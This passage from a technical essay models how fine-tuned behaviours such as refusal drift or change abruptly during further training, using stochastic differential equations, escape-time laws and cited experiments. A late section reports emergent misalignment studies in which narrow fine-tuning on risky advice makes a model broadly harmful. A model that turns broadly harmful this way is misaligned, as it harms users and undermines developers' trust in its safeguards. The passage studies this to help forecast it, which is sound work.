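If the behaviour loss is lowest at $w = 0$ and the run starts there, the expected behaviour loss is $\tfrac12 F V_k$, where $F$ is the curvature of the behaviour loss along the same direction. With many directions, the expected loss is half the trace of the product of the Fisher matrix and the weight covariance.

When $\eta = 0.001$, $c/S = 1$, $F = 10$ and $h = 1$, the variance settles at 0.0005 within a few thousand steps, and the expected behaviour loss stays at 0.0025 for the rest of the run. If $h = 0$ instead, the variance after 100,000 steps is 0.1 and the expected behaviour loss is 0.5, which is 200 times as large and still growing.

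Suppose the model initially refuses 95% of the time and the log-odds of refusal change in proportion to $w$. In the confined direction, about 95% of runs end with a refusal rate between 91% and 97%. In the flat direction, about 26% of runs end with a refusal rate below 50%, while half of all runs refuse more often than at the start. Diffusion has no preferred direction, so it predicts a wide spread between runs more than a steady decline. For changes as large as those in the flat direction, the quadratic formula is inaccurate, giving an expected KL divergence of 0.5 when the exact value is about 0.8.

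Weight decay also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, pulling it towards zero rather than towards its fine-tuned value. With a decay coefficient of 0.01, a weight in a flat direction would shrink in every run to 37% of its starting value over the same 100,000 steps.

### Why flat directions are usually quiet

The flat example assumed that gradient noise was as large in the flat direction as in the curved one, which is unusual. With a squared-error loss, the gradient on one example is the model's error on it multiplied by the gradient of the model's output. If moving the weights in some direction doesn't change the model's output on any training example, the loss is flat in that direction, but every example's gradient also has zero component in it, so SGD doesn't move the weights that way.

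Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien (2024), in *Stochastic Differential Equations Models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point out that in linear regression, SGD on $n$ examples moves the weights only in the directions that the $n$ inputs span, however many weights there are. They argue that an SDE should confine its noise to the same directions. The noise in their SDE also grows with the model's errors. If some setting of the weights fits every example, the noise vanishes as the weights approach it, and they settle there even if the learning rate stays constant. Otherwise, the noise persists and the weights keep fluctuating.

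In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in networks made only of matrix multiplications. The noise along each feature peaked before the network had fully learned that feature, then fell to zero. Without noise in the labels, the long-run distribution for each feature collapsed to a single point. The derivation relies on simplifying assumptions about the weights, but the pattern held in experiments that relaxed them.

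Language models rarely reach this resting state, because most text could continue in more than one way. Even a model that gave every continuation its true probability would have gradient noise. Its gradient covariance across examples, $C$, would equal the Hessian $H$, because both equal the Fisher matrix on the training data, so the noise would be weak in directions where curvature is small. However, a model can memorise a small fine-tuning set over many epochs. The noise then becomes very small, although it never quite reaches zero under a log-probability loss.

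Suppose that the variance of the minibatch gradient is proportional to the curvature, so that $c/S = \rho h$ for some constant $\rho$. The variance of the weights becomes

$$V_k = \frac{\eta\rho}{2}\left(1 - e^{-2h\eta k}\right).$$

Every curved direction now has the same final variance, though flatter directions take longer to reach it. The expected behaviour loss cannot exceed $\eta\rho\,\mathrm{tr}(F)/4$, however long training runs. The table compares the two assumptions for the example above, with $\rho = 1$.

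| Curvature $h$ | Equal noise, 1,000 steps | Equal noise, 100,000 steps | Noise proportional to curvature, 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0022 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.0045 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.22 | 0.0022 |
| 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.45 | 0.0005 |
| 0 | 0.0050 | 0.50 | 0 |

The forecast for a flat direction therefore depends almost entirely on how much noise it has. Huang and Deng warn that the usual approximations linking noise to curvature can be poor in realistic settings, so a forecaster should measure the noise along the directions that most affect the behaviour.

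Low gradient noise limits a weight's drift less under Adam than under SGD, because Adam rescales gradients so that, when noise dominates, a weight with small gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. The earlier estimate that noise moves a typical weight by 10% of its size in 40,000 Adam steps therefore applies even to weights with little gradient noise, provided their gradients are well above the constant $\epsilon$. The movement is smaller if the loss curves enough to pull the weight back.

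### Experiments on confined and diffusing directions

Ignashin and colleagues tested whether SGD stays confined in some directions and diffuses in others, using two networks small enough that they could compute the full Hessian. The first was an image classifier with 386 weights, trained on handwritten digits. They started 1,000 SGD runs from the same trained weights and measured the variance along each eigenvector of the Hessian. Most curvatures were close to zero or slightly negative, and the largest was about 6. The variance quickly levelled off in sharp directions but kept growing throughout the run in nearly flat ones.

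The second network was a language model with about 960 weights, which learned to shift each letter of Shakespeare's text by one place in the alphabet. Its largest curvature was about 217, but its directions separated in the same way as the first network's. In both networks the covariance matrix was nearly diagonal in the Hessian's eigenvectors, which supports treating each direction as a separate one-weight problem.

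Their formula adds a small constant to the curvature in the noise term, so that flat directions have a little noise instead of none. Diffusion in any one flat direction is very slow, but there are so many that runs still move noticeably apart. The formula leaves the overall size of the noise as a free constant, so the experiments tested the pattern across directions more than the amount of movement. A variance that is still growing at the end of a run may level off later. At a learning rate of 0.001, for example, the variance in a direction with curvature 0.01 takes about 100,000 steps to level off.

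The 6.6-million-weight language model from the same work gave evidence only about confinement. Its starting point had some directions of negative curvature, which prevented a direct test of diffusion. The variance was roughly the same in all the sharp directions, as proportional noise predicts, but this is a weak test because their curvatures differed by less than a fifth.

In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) resumed training of ResNet-18, an image classifier already trained on the ImageNet dataset, and plotted the path of its weights along two directions whose curvatures differed by a factor of about six. The weights spread about equally far in both. If the noise had been equally strong in both directions, the variance would have been about six times as large in the flatter one.

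Going through the data in epochs confines the weights further, because the noise partly cancels over each pass. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated the effect for a quadratic loss. The variance of the weights is the same as with independent sampling in directions above a certain curvature, and much lower in flatter directions. A displacement decays within about $1/(\eta h)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ is the curvature. In sharp directions this takes less than an epoch, so the effect of earlier noise fades before later noise can cancel it. With 250 steps per epoch and a learning rate of 0.001, the decay time equals one epoch at a curvature of 4. In Ignashin and colleagues' image classifier, sampling without replacement greatly reduced the spread between runs but left the average path nearly the same.

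### Slow motion along equally good solutions

Noise can also move the weights systematically through a set of solutions with the same training loss. Consider a model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, whose output is $v\sqrt{1+u^2}$ when the correct output is 0. The loss is

$$L = \tfrac12(1+u^2)\,v^2,$$

which is zero whenever $v = 0$, whatever the value of $u$. The curvature across this line of solutions is $1+u^2$, so the solutions near $u = 0$ are the flattest.

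Now add label noise, a fresh random error in the correct answer at every step, whose average over a minibatch has variance $\rho$. The gradient noise in $v$ then has variance $\rho(1+u^2)$, which is proportional to the curvature, so $v$ fluctuates around zero with variance $\eta\rho/2$. The slope of the loss in $u$ is $uv^2$. It vanishes at $v = 0$, but its average is $u\eta\rho/2$, because $v^2$ is never negative. Each step multiplies that slope by another factor of $\eta$, so after $k$ steps

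$$u_k \approx u_0\,e^{-\eta^2\rho k/2}.$$

The fast jitter in $v$ therefore pushes $u$ slowly towards the flattest solution, taking on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps. With $\eta = 0.001$, $\rho = 1$ and $u_0 = 1$, 100,000 steps move $u$ by about 5%, and halving it takes 1.4 million. If the behaviour loss has curvature 10 in $u$, it reaches 0.012 after 100,000 steps and 0.77 after a million. The average training loss, measured against the correct labels, falls only from 0.0005 to 0.00025 as $u$ goes from 1 to 0, so a developer who watched only that loss would probably miss the change.

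Unlike diffusion, this motion goes in the same direction in every run, so it changes the average behaviour. The behaviour loss also grows at first with the square of the number of steps, whereas under diffusion it grows in proportion to the number of steps.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, identified this effect for general networks with a squared-error loss. They showed that a solution with zero training error attracts SGD with label noise only if it locally minimises, among such solutions, the average squared gradient of the model's output on the training data. When they fitted a small network to one-dimensional data, training first brought the error close to zero and then, over a much longer time, changed the fitted curve between the data points. The final curve had a length of about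 4.3, compared with 5.2 without label noise. The data fixed the curve only at the data points, so its shape elsewhere was free to change, as a behaviour outside the training data would be.

That analysis covered only a small movement near one solution. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended it to longer paths. They proved that SGD with label noise approaches a stationary point of the training loss plus a penalty on sharpness. For small learning rates the penalty is

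$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4S}\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise on one example. In the two-weight model, $\rho = \sigma^2/S$, and the slope of this penalty in $u$ is $u\eta\rho/2$, as above.

They also tested the effect on a ResNet-18 image classifier, starting from weights with 100% training accuracy but poor test accuracy. Ordinary minibatch SGD would have stayed at these weights, because both the gradient and its noise vanish at a solution that fits every example. With label noise, the weights moved to flatter solutions. The run that started at 76% test accuracy reached the level of a normally trained network, and one that started at 48% came within one percentage point of it. Moving between solutions with the same original training loss therefore had a large effect on test accuracy. Accuracy improved here, but drift towards flatter solutions could weaken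 a fine-tuned behaviour if those solutions lack it.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, derived an SDE for motion along the set of solutions. It allows any noise covariance and describes about $1/\eta^2$ steps in the limit of a small learning rate. Noise along the set causes diffusion, while noise across it causes a systematic drift. Label noise produces only the drift, which lowers the trace of the Hessian. Noise of equal strength in every direction produces both diffusion and drift, and the drift instead lowers the sum of the logarithms of the nonzero curvatures. The number of steps needed to cross a barrier generally grows exponentially with $1/\eta$, so at small learning rates this slow motion happens first.

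Training with ordinary minibatch noise need not settle at a fixed solution. Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which SGD cycles forever, and Huang and Deng caution that the tendency toward flatter solutions depends on the model. Forecasting the drift requires knowing the noise covariance and how the curvature changes along the set of solutions, not just that SGD generally tends toward flatness.

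Blanc and colleagues note that training with label noise is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains each input twice, with two conflicting answers. Text often has this property, since the same words can have different continuations. The label-noise analysis may therefore be relevant to language models, even though developers rarely alter the correct answers at random. In the ideal case where $C = H$, the constant $\rho$ is $1/S$. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 16, halving $u$ in the two-weight example would take about 22 million steps. Momentum of 0.9 at the same nominal learning rate makes the motion about 100 times faster per step, reducing this to about 220,000 steps. So the effect is likely to be negligible in a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps at such settings, but it could matter in a long run at a high learning rate.

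*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) derives a separate slow equation for Adam's motion near the set of solutions over about $1/\eta^2$ steps, and finds that Adam reduces a different measure of sharpness from the one SGD reduces. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that a model trained with Adam will drift towards the same solutions as one trained with SGD. At $\eta = 10^{-5}$, $1/\eta^2$ is ten billion steps, but this is the scale on which weights move by amounts of order 1. Typical weights are much smaller than 1, so a noticeable change could come far sooner.

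### Anomalous diffusion

In Brownian motion, the average squared distance from the start grows in proportion to the number of steps. Trained networks often follow a different power law,

$$|w_k - w_0|^2 \propto k^a,$$

where an exponent other than 1 indicates anomalous diffusion. Kunin and colleagues resumed training of five image classifiers for 10 epochs after their performance had converged. The size of each step stayed nearly constant, but the distance from the starting weights kept growing, roughly as a power of the number of steps.

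A mixture of ordinary Ornstein–Uhlenbeck processes can produce an exponent below 1. At any moment the sharper directions have stopped spreading and the flatter ones have not, so the total squared distance grows more slowly as more directions level off. For example, if noise is proportional to curvature and the number of directions with curvature above $h$ falls as $h^{-a}$, with $a$ between 0 and 1, the total grows as $k^a$. An exponent above 1 can mean that the network is still improving, because movement at a constant velocity gives an exponent of 2.

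Momentum also affects the exponent. In the model that Kunin and colleagues use, weights oscillate along a direction when its curvature exceeds

$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2}{2\eta(1+\beta)},$$

apart from a small correction for weight decay. With their default settings of $\eta = 10^{-4}$ and $\beta = 0.9$, this threshold is about 26. Oscillating weights partly retrace their path, which lowers the exponent. Raising the learning rate makes more directions oscillate, and in experiments on ResNet-18 a higher learning rate did give a lower exponent. Each step was larger, however, so a lower exponent does not necessarily mean a shorter distance within a given run.

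The exponent can also change during training. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) reports that small networks trained on an artificial dataset spread faster than Brownian motion early on and more slowly later. A forecaster who fits the exponent to early steps may therefore overestimate later movement. Extrapolating from 1,000 to 100,000 steps multiplies the predicted squared distance by 10 if the exponent is 0.5, by 100 if it is 1 and by about 250 if it is 1.2.

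The distance a model's weights move can be a poor guide to how much its outputs change. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) measured both during the training of language models. Early in training, the exponent for growth over time was 1.2 for the weights and 0.8 for the log-probabilities the models gave to texts. Later it was about 1 for the weights, as in Brownian motion, but only about 0.2 for the log-probabilities. If the outputs had depended equally on all the directions in which the weights were diffusing, both exponents would have been close to 1. Most of the late movement therefore seems to have been in directions that hardly affected the models' predictions.

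None of these experiments measured a fine-tuned behaviour such as refusal. The language-model result comes closest, but the training objective directly constrains the probabilities of ordinary text and may not constrain refusals at all. Over a hundredfold increase in steps, an exponent of 0.2 would multiply the behaviour loss by about 2.5, while an exponent of 1 would multiply it by 100. To estimate the exponent for a given behaviour, a forecaster would have to fit it to the behaviour loss measured at several checkpoints, rather than to the distance the weights have moved.

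## Forecasting a jump from one learned solution to another

Gradual drift leaves the weights in the basin where they started, but a jump over a barrier can change a behaviour that had long seemed stable within a short stretch of training. Forecasting such a jump means estimating an escape time, which depends exponentially on quantities that are hard to measure.

### The Eyring–Kramers law

The standard formula comes from the Langevin model, in which noise has the same strength in every direction and at every point:

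$$dw_t = -\nabla L(w_t)\,dt + \sqrt{2T}\;dW_t.$$

Matching the noise to the SDE for SGD gives a temperature of $T = \eta c/(2S)$, where $c$ is again the variance of the gradient across examples. The lowest way out of a basin leads over a saddle, which is like a mountain pass: the loss falls away on both sides along one direction and rises along all the others. When the temperature is much smaller than the barrier height $\Delta L$, the mean escape time is

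$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \approx \frac{2\pi}{\mu}\,\sqrt{\frac{|\det H_z|}{\det H_0}}\;e^{\Delta L/T}.$$

$H_0$ and $H_z$ are the Hessians at the minimum and at the saddle, and $\mu$ is the size of the saddle's one negative curvature.

The exponential reflects how rarely the weights climb as high as the saddle. In the long run, the model spends time at each point in proportion to $e^{-L/T}$, so a point at height $\Delta L$ gets only $e^{-\Delta L/T}$ as much time as the bottom of the basin. The square root compares the width of the basin with the width of the pass. Each determinant is a product of curvatures, so the root is large when the basin is wide and the pass is narrow, and escape then takes longer. Small differences in curvature compound over many dimensions. If each of 1,000 directions is 1% more curved at the saddle than at the minimum, the root is about 145. The factor $1/\mu$ sets how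 long the weights stay near the saddle before they slide off.

Only the exponential depends on the temperature. Suppose the barrier is ten times the temperature, so the exponential is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Halving the learning rate halves the temperature and turns $e^{10}$ into $e^{20}$, which multiplies the mean escape time by about 22,000. Each step also covers half as much time, so the expected number of steps to escape grows by a factor of about 44,000. Doubling the batch size instead would halve the temperature without shortening the steps, so the number of steps would grow by a factor of about 22,000.

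The loss $(w^2-1)^2$, for example, has minima at $-1$ and $1$ with curvature 8, and a barrier of height 1 between them, where the curvature is $-4$. The mean escape time is $1.11\,e^{1/T}$. At $T = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.001, this is about 24.5 million steps. Halving the learning rate also halves $T$, which raises the escape time to about 1.1 trillion steps. *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* simulated this loss at temperatures from 0.22 to 0.50 and counted the crossings. The measured rates were between 0.81 and 1.30 times the predicted ones, even though the barrier was only two to five times the temperature.

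At low temperature, escape times from an ordinary basin are close to exponentially distributed, so the chance of escape within $n$ steps is about $1 - e^{-n/N}$, where $N$ is the mean number of steps to escape. If $N$ is 24.5 million, a run of 100,000 steps has a 0.4% chance of escaping, and half of all runs escape within 17 million steps. A 10% error in $\Delta L/T$ would change the predicted mean by a factor of 2.7.

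### Rival laws for SGD

SGD does not have the same noise everywhere, and researchers have derived different escape laws from different descriptions of its noise. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, assume that near a minimum the covariance of the minibatch gradient equals the Hessian divided by the batch size. Along a direction with curvature $h$, the temperature is then $\eta h/(2S)$, so a sharp minimum is hotter than a flat one. Their mean escape time is

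$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \approx \frac{2\pi}{h_z}\exp\left[\frac{2S\,\Delta L}{\eta}\left(\frac{q}{h_0} + \frac{1-q}{h_z}\right)\right].$$

Here $h_0$ and $h_z$ are the sizes of the curvature along the escape direction at the minimum and at the saddle, and $q$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. The exponent now contains the curvature as well as the barrier. On a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, the entries of the two matrices had a correlation of up to 0.999, which supports the assumption about the noise.

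This law sets a rough limit on when jumps are worth forecasting. If $h_0$ and $h_z$ are equal, the exponent is $2S\,\Delta L/(\eta h)$. Training needs $\eta h$ to stay below about 2, so the exponent exceeds $S\,\Delta L$. With a batch of 64 and a barrier of 0.5, the exponent is above 32 and the escape time exceeds $10^{13}$ in units of $1/h$. So under this law, large batches make all but the lowest barriers practically impossible to cross.

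Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, argue that the noise also changes on the way up, because under a squared-error loss it grows with the model's errors. If the size of the errors is unrelated to the gradients of the model's outputs, the covariance of the minibatch gradient is about $2L(w)H_0/S$. They then measure time with a clock that runs faster where the loss is higher. On this clock the noise is constant and the drift follows the slope of $\log L$. The height of the barrier is therefore the logarithm of a ratio of losses, and the escape time is a power of that ratio:

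$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \approx \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{h_0 h_z}}\left(\frac{L_z}{L_0}\right)^{S/(\eta h_0)\,+\,1\,-\,n/2}.$$

$L_0$ and $L_z$ are the losses at the minimum and the saddle, and $n$ is the number of directions with substantial curvature. Escape is faster when $n$ is larger, and a minimum is unstable if $n$ exceeds $2(S/(\eta h_0)+1)$.

Under heavy-tailed noise, a single large jump can carry a run past the saddle, so the waiting time depends on the saddle's distance and hardly on its height. The evidence reviewed earlier mostly favours gradient noise with finite variance, but the possibility of heavy-tailed noise matters because it would lead to very different forecasts.

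This example compares the four laws for one weight, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch of one example. The curvature is 1 at the minimum and $-1$ at the saddle, and the loss is 0.5 at the minimum and 1 at the saddle. The first three laws have the same temperature at the minimum, 0.05, which is a tenth of the barrier. For the fourth, the example assumes that the chance of the noise in one gradient pushing towards the saddle with a strength above $x$ is $\tfrac12x^{-1.5}$. If the loss is a parabola that joins smoothly to an inverted one, the saddle is 1.41 from the minimum, so a single step from the minimum crosses it when the strength exceeds 14.1. The table gives the mean number of steps to escape, with $q = \tfrac12$. The last column counts only single jumps.

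| Case | Constant noise | Xie and colleagues | Mori and colleagues | Heavy-tailed jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.4 million | 1.4 million | 91,000 | 106 |
| Half the learning rate | 61 billion | 61 billion | 186 million | 301 |
| Minimum twice as sharp, same barrier | 980,000 | 114,000 | 2,000 | 86 |
| Both losses lower by 0.4 | 1.4 million | 1.4 million | 9.3 billion | 106 |

In the starting case, the laws' forecasts differ by a factor of 13,000. Halving the learning rate multiplies the number of steps by 44,000 under the first two laws, by about 2,000 under the third and by less than 3 under the last. Lowering both losses leaves the barrier at 0.5, so most of the forecasts don't change. But it raises the ratio of the losses from 2 to 6, which makes escape take about 100,000 times as long under the power law.

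The choice between the second and third laws depends on the fine-tuning data. The power law suits a small dataset that the model memorises, because the noise then fades with the loss. Under this law, the memorised solution becomes very hard to leave. Mori and colleagues report that noise also seems to grow in proportion to the loss for the log-probability loss of classifiers. On varied text, however, gradient noise persists even in an ideal language model, and it has the covariance that Xie and colleagues assume. In either case, the theorems that justify the SDE do not cover times this long, so the forecaster has no guarantee that SGD follows any of these laws.

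### Minima that form connected sets

The classical law fails for a network with exactly flat directions. The determinant at the minimum is then zero, and the formula gives an infinite escape time at every temperature. Wang and Zhu avoid this by replacing the determinant with a volume. Let $V(u)$ be the volume of the set of weights near the bottom of the basin whose loss is less than $u$ above the minimum. For small $u$,

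$$V(u) \approx a\,u^{\lambda}\,\bigl(\ln(1/u)\bigr)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient from singular learning theory, which studies models whose best weights form a connected set. The whole number $m$ is the multiplicity of $\lambda$, and when $m = 1$ there is no logarithm.

For one weight with loss $w^2$, the weights with loss below $u$ lie between $-u^{1/2}$ and $u^{1/2}$, so the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is $\tfrac12$. With loss $w^4$, they lie between $-u^{1/4}$ and $u^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = \tfrac14$. An ordinary minimum in $d$ dimensions, where the loss is quadratic in every direction, has $\lambda = d/2$. Each direction that is shallower than quadratic lowers $\lambda$, and an exactly flat direction contributes nothing to it. When $\lambda$ is small, the volume of weights with loss below $u$ shrinks slowly as $u$ approaches zero.

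If $K$ is a constant that depends on the shape of the basin and the saddle, the mean escape time is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \approx K\,T^{\lambda-d/2}\,\bigl(\ln(1/T)\bigr)^{m-1}\,e^{\Delta L/T}.$$

The power of $T$ comes from the ratio of the probability inside the basin, which is proportional to $T^\lambda$ apart from the logarithm, to the flow of probability over the saddle, which is proportional to $T^{d/2}e^{-\Delta L/T}$. At low temperature, a smaller $\lambda$ puts more probability in the basin but leaves the flow over the saddle unchanged. A smaller share of the probability therefore escapes per unit of time, and the weights stay in the basin longer.

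At a temperature of 0.01, lowering $\lambda$ by 1 multiplies the escape time by 100, apart from any change in $K$. $\lambda$ falls by 1 when two ordinary directions become exactly flat. If ten do, it falls by 5 and the factor is $10^{10}$. A barrier of 0.1 contributes only $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, at that temperature, so the shape of the basin could matter more than the height of its barrier. If two basins share a saddle and have equally low minima, the ratio of their escape times equals the ratio of their long-run probabilities. Weak noise therefore favours the solution with the smaller learning coefficient in the long run.

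Wang and Zhu analyse a loss with two weights in which one basin's minima form a circle. The curvature across the circle is positive except at one point, where it vanishes. This gives $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and $m = 2$, so the mean escape time is proportional to $T^{-1/2}\ln(1/T)\,e^{\Delta L/T}$. The barrier $\Delta L$ is about 0.74. Halving the temperature $T$ from a tenth of the barrier multiplies the escape time by about 39,000, compared with 22,000 under the classical law.

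The theorem makes several assumptions that do not match SGD. The most serious is that the noise is equally strong in every direction. In the formula, flat directions lengthen a run's stay by giving it more room to spread out, but SGD usually has little noise in those directions, so a run may never spread into that room. The power law of Mori and colleagues also predicts a longer stay when fewer directions are curved, but extra room cannot be the reason, because the law assumes that the weights do not move along the flat directions at all.

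Wang and Zhu also assume that the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Networks with smooth activation functions can satisfy this, but those with the common ReLU function, which has a kink, generally do not. The weights are assumed to be periodic, like angles, so they cannot grow without bound. Wang and Zhu further assume that there are exactly two connected sets of minima, both with zero loss, and that every lowest route between them passes through one ordinary saddle. The formula is a limit as the temperature goes to zero, with no bound on its error at any nonzero temperature, and Wang and Zhu warn that the logarithm can make convergence slow.

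### Grokking as escape over a barrier

Some of the closest tests of escape theory concern grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later, and abruptly. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) reproduced such delays in a network with three layers of matrix multiplications and 170 weights. The data contained two features, and a penalty on large weights created a local minimum in which the network used only the stronger one. From a random start, the network learned both features in about 10 epochs, but when it started in the local minimum, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then escaped suddenly.

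They then varied the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.005 with a batch size of 64. The logarithm of the escape time was nearly linear in $S/\eta$ ($R^2 = 0.991$), as the Eyring–Kramers law predicts. The slope gave a barrier of about 0.15, roughly fifty times their theoretical barrier of about 0.003 along the lowest path. They attribute the difference to the other 169 dimensions, whose curvature and volume make the escape path harder to find.

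That explanation does not follow from the classical law, in which the other dimensions affect only the determinants. These multiply the escape time by the same factor at every temperature, so they shift the line without changing its slope. There are simpler explanations. Ersoy and Wiesner give the temperature only as proportional to $\eta/S$, and if the constant were fifty times too large, the fitted barrier would be too. The theoretical value is also hard to reproduce. Integrating their condition for stationary points from the local minimum to the top of the barrier gives about 0.03, which would reduce the difference to a factor of five.

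A straight line also doesn't show which law is right. Both Xie and colleagues and Mori and colleagues predict one as well, because $S/\eta$ multiplies the exponent in all three formulas, but the slope means something different in each. Given the range of learning rates, the exponent $\Delta L/T$ must also have varied tenfold across the runs. If it had been 2 in the fastest, it would have been 20 in the slowest, which would have taken about 66 million times as long. The fastest runs therefore probably had a barrier no higher than about twice the temperature, which is too low for the law to be reliable. A forecaster who repeats this kind of fit should also convert steps to model time first, because over a tenfold range of learning rates the conversion alone changes the logarithm of the number of steps by 2.3.

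Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, reached a different conclusion about a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 97. The study looked for the moment when a network's internal representation first separates into distinct concepts. An indicator computed from the network's hidden states showed that the unseparated state had become unstable within about 40 steps, but the network generalised only thousands of steps later. Weight decay controlled the delay. The network generalised after 8,900 steps on average at a weight decay of 1.0, and after about 147,000 at 0.1.

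Yang fitted two formulas to the delays at six levels of weight decay. One was a version of Kramers' law in which weight decay lowers the barrier, so the delay falls exponentially as weight decay rises. The other was a power law, in which the delay is proportional to weight decay to the power $-1.23$. The power law fitted much better, by 19.3 on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models. But its errors exceeded the 10% that Yang reports, reaching 26% at a weight decay of 0.2. Yang concludes that systematic drift ended the delay and that the network did not have to cross a barrier.

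This is good evidence that a long delay followed by a sudden change need not be an escape. It is weak evidence about Kramers' law for SGD, because the network trained on all its data at every step and so had no minibatch noise. Yang varied the weight decay. Without it the network never generalised, but those runs lasted only 50,000 steps, too short to rule out a delay like the one at a weight decay of 0.1. To distinguish drift from escape, a forecaster could repeat the run with several batch sizes. The delay would be nearly the same in each run if the cause were drift, but would grow exponentially with batch size if it were escape.

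Language models do show escape that follows Kramers' law, but during text generation rather than training. Farid measured how often GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models, stop repeating the same phrase. The rate depended on the sampling temperature as the law predicts, with the model's preference for the repeated word as the barrier. The weights are fixed during generation, so the result doesn't give an escape time for a fine-tuned behaviour.

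### Freezing into one valley

Escape laws assume a fixed basin, but early in training the loss surface around the weights changes as the weights move. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied when a run stops jumping between solutions. They trained networks on handwritten digits with SGD, copied them at many points during training, and continued each copy with full-batch gradient descent. Without noise, a copy moves to the bottom of whatever basin it is in. They compared which test images each copy misclassified to decide whether two copies had reached the same solution.

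Copies made early in the run ended in different solutions. Copies made after a certain time, which the researchers call the freezing time, all ended in similar ones. The final valleys were flatter than those the run had visited earlier. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times at each of many settings, with learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500. Measured in model time, freezing came later when $\eta/S$ was larger. At most settings, freezing came by the time the network classified every training image correctly.

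A model with two valleys explains the pattern. As training proceeds, the barrier between the valleys rises and both valleys become flatter. Flattening weakens the noise because the noise covariance is proportional to the curvature. In the formula of Xie and colleagues, both changes raise the exponent. If the barrier doubles and the curvature halves, an exponent of 5 becomes 20, and escape takes more than three million times as long. Jumps therefore stop even though the learning rate and batch size stay the same. The flatter valley is also harder to leave, so a run that jumps back and forth is more likely to end there.

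If fine-tuning works in the same way, the risk of a jump is greatest soon after the objective changes, and a single escape time for the whole run would be misleading. But Yang and colleagues started from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from weights that pre-training has already shaped. A forecaster could easily adapt their experiment by continuing copies of a fine-tuning run without noise and comparing their refusals instead of their errors on test images. If copies made after a certain point all refuse the same prompts, the run has probably settled on one solution.

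### Whether two behaviours have separate basins

These laws apply only if a barrier separates the old behaviour from the new one. The usual check is to measure the loss along the straight line between two trained models' weights. If the loss never rises above its value at the two ends, there is no barrier. If it does rise, a curved path may still avoid the increase. The true barrier is the lowest maximum over all paths, so the straight line gives an upper bound on it, and an escape time calculated from that line is an upper estimate of how long the behaviour will last.

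Xie and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Draxler and colleagues, which found that curved, nearly flat paths often connect the minima of deep networks, although other paths between them cross high saddles. If a nearly flat path connects a model that refuses harmful requests to one that does not, the weights can move along it with little change in loss, and the relevant forecast is the one for slow drift, described in the previous section.

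The most relevant evidence on language models comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. The model could learn to give bad advice only about finance (the narrow solution) or to be broadly harmful (the general solution). Both would fit the training data, so if they had separate basins, noise or a different schedule might sometimes lead training to the narrow one.

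Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such alternatives. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with LoRA, using several learning-rate schedules. Some lowered the rate smoothly, and others raised it again from time to time, which should help a run leave one basin and find another. They looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss also behaved better on general questions. The largest such difference was small, and it shrank as they evaluated more responses, as a difference due to sampling noise would.

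They therefore found no sign of a separate, better-behaved solution. They point out that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all produce the broad misbehaviour. They tested the schedules on only one model and one dataset, and did not measure a barrier or a temperature. A narrow solution could exist behind a barrier that no schedule produced enough noise to cross. In most of their wider comparisons, misbehaviour rose as the training loss fell, which suggests that how closely a model fitted the bad examples mattered more than which basin it was in.

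Turner, Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions directly in work that began in 2025. Zhang and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the general solution was much easier to reach than the narrow one by measures of efficiency and stability. This makes a lasting narrow solution less likely, but stability in this sense does not measure escape time. If a model stays narrow only because its developer penalises changes in its behaviour on other questions, the narrow solution may not be a minimum of the ordinary training loss. When training continues without the penalty, the average gradient can change the behaviour by pulling the weights towards the general solution, with no barrier to cross.

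## Forecasting the effect of a learning-rate schedule

The forecasts of drift and escape assumed a constant learning rate, but most developers lower it towards the end of a run, a practice called annealing. Annealing makes the weights fluctuate less for the rest of the run. It can also leave the finished model easier to damage, an effect that an SDE with a fixed loss surface does not capture.

### Constant, cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules

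Most schedules start with a warm-up to a peak learning rate. A constant schedule then stays at the peak. A cosine schedule, the most popular choice for pre-training language models, lowers the rate along half a cosine wave:

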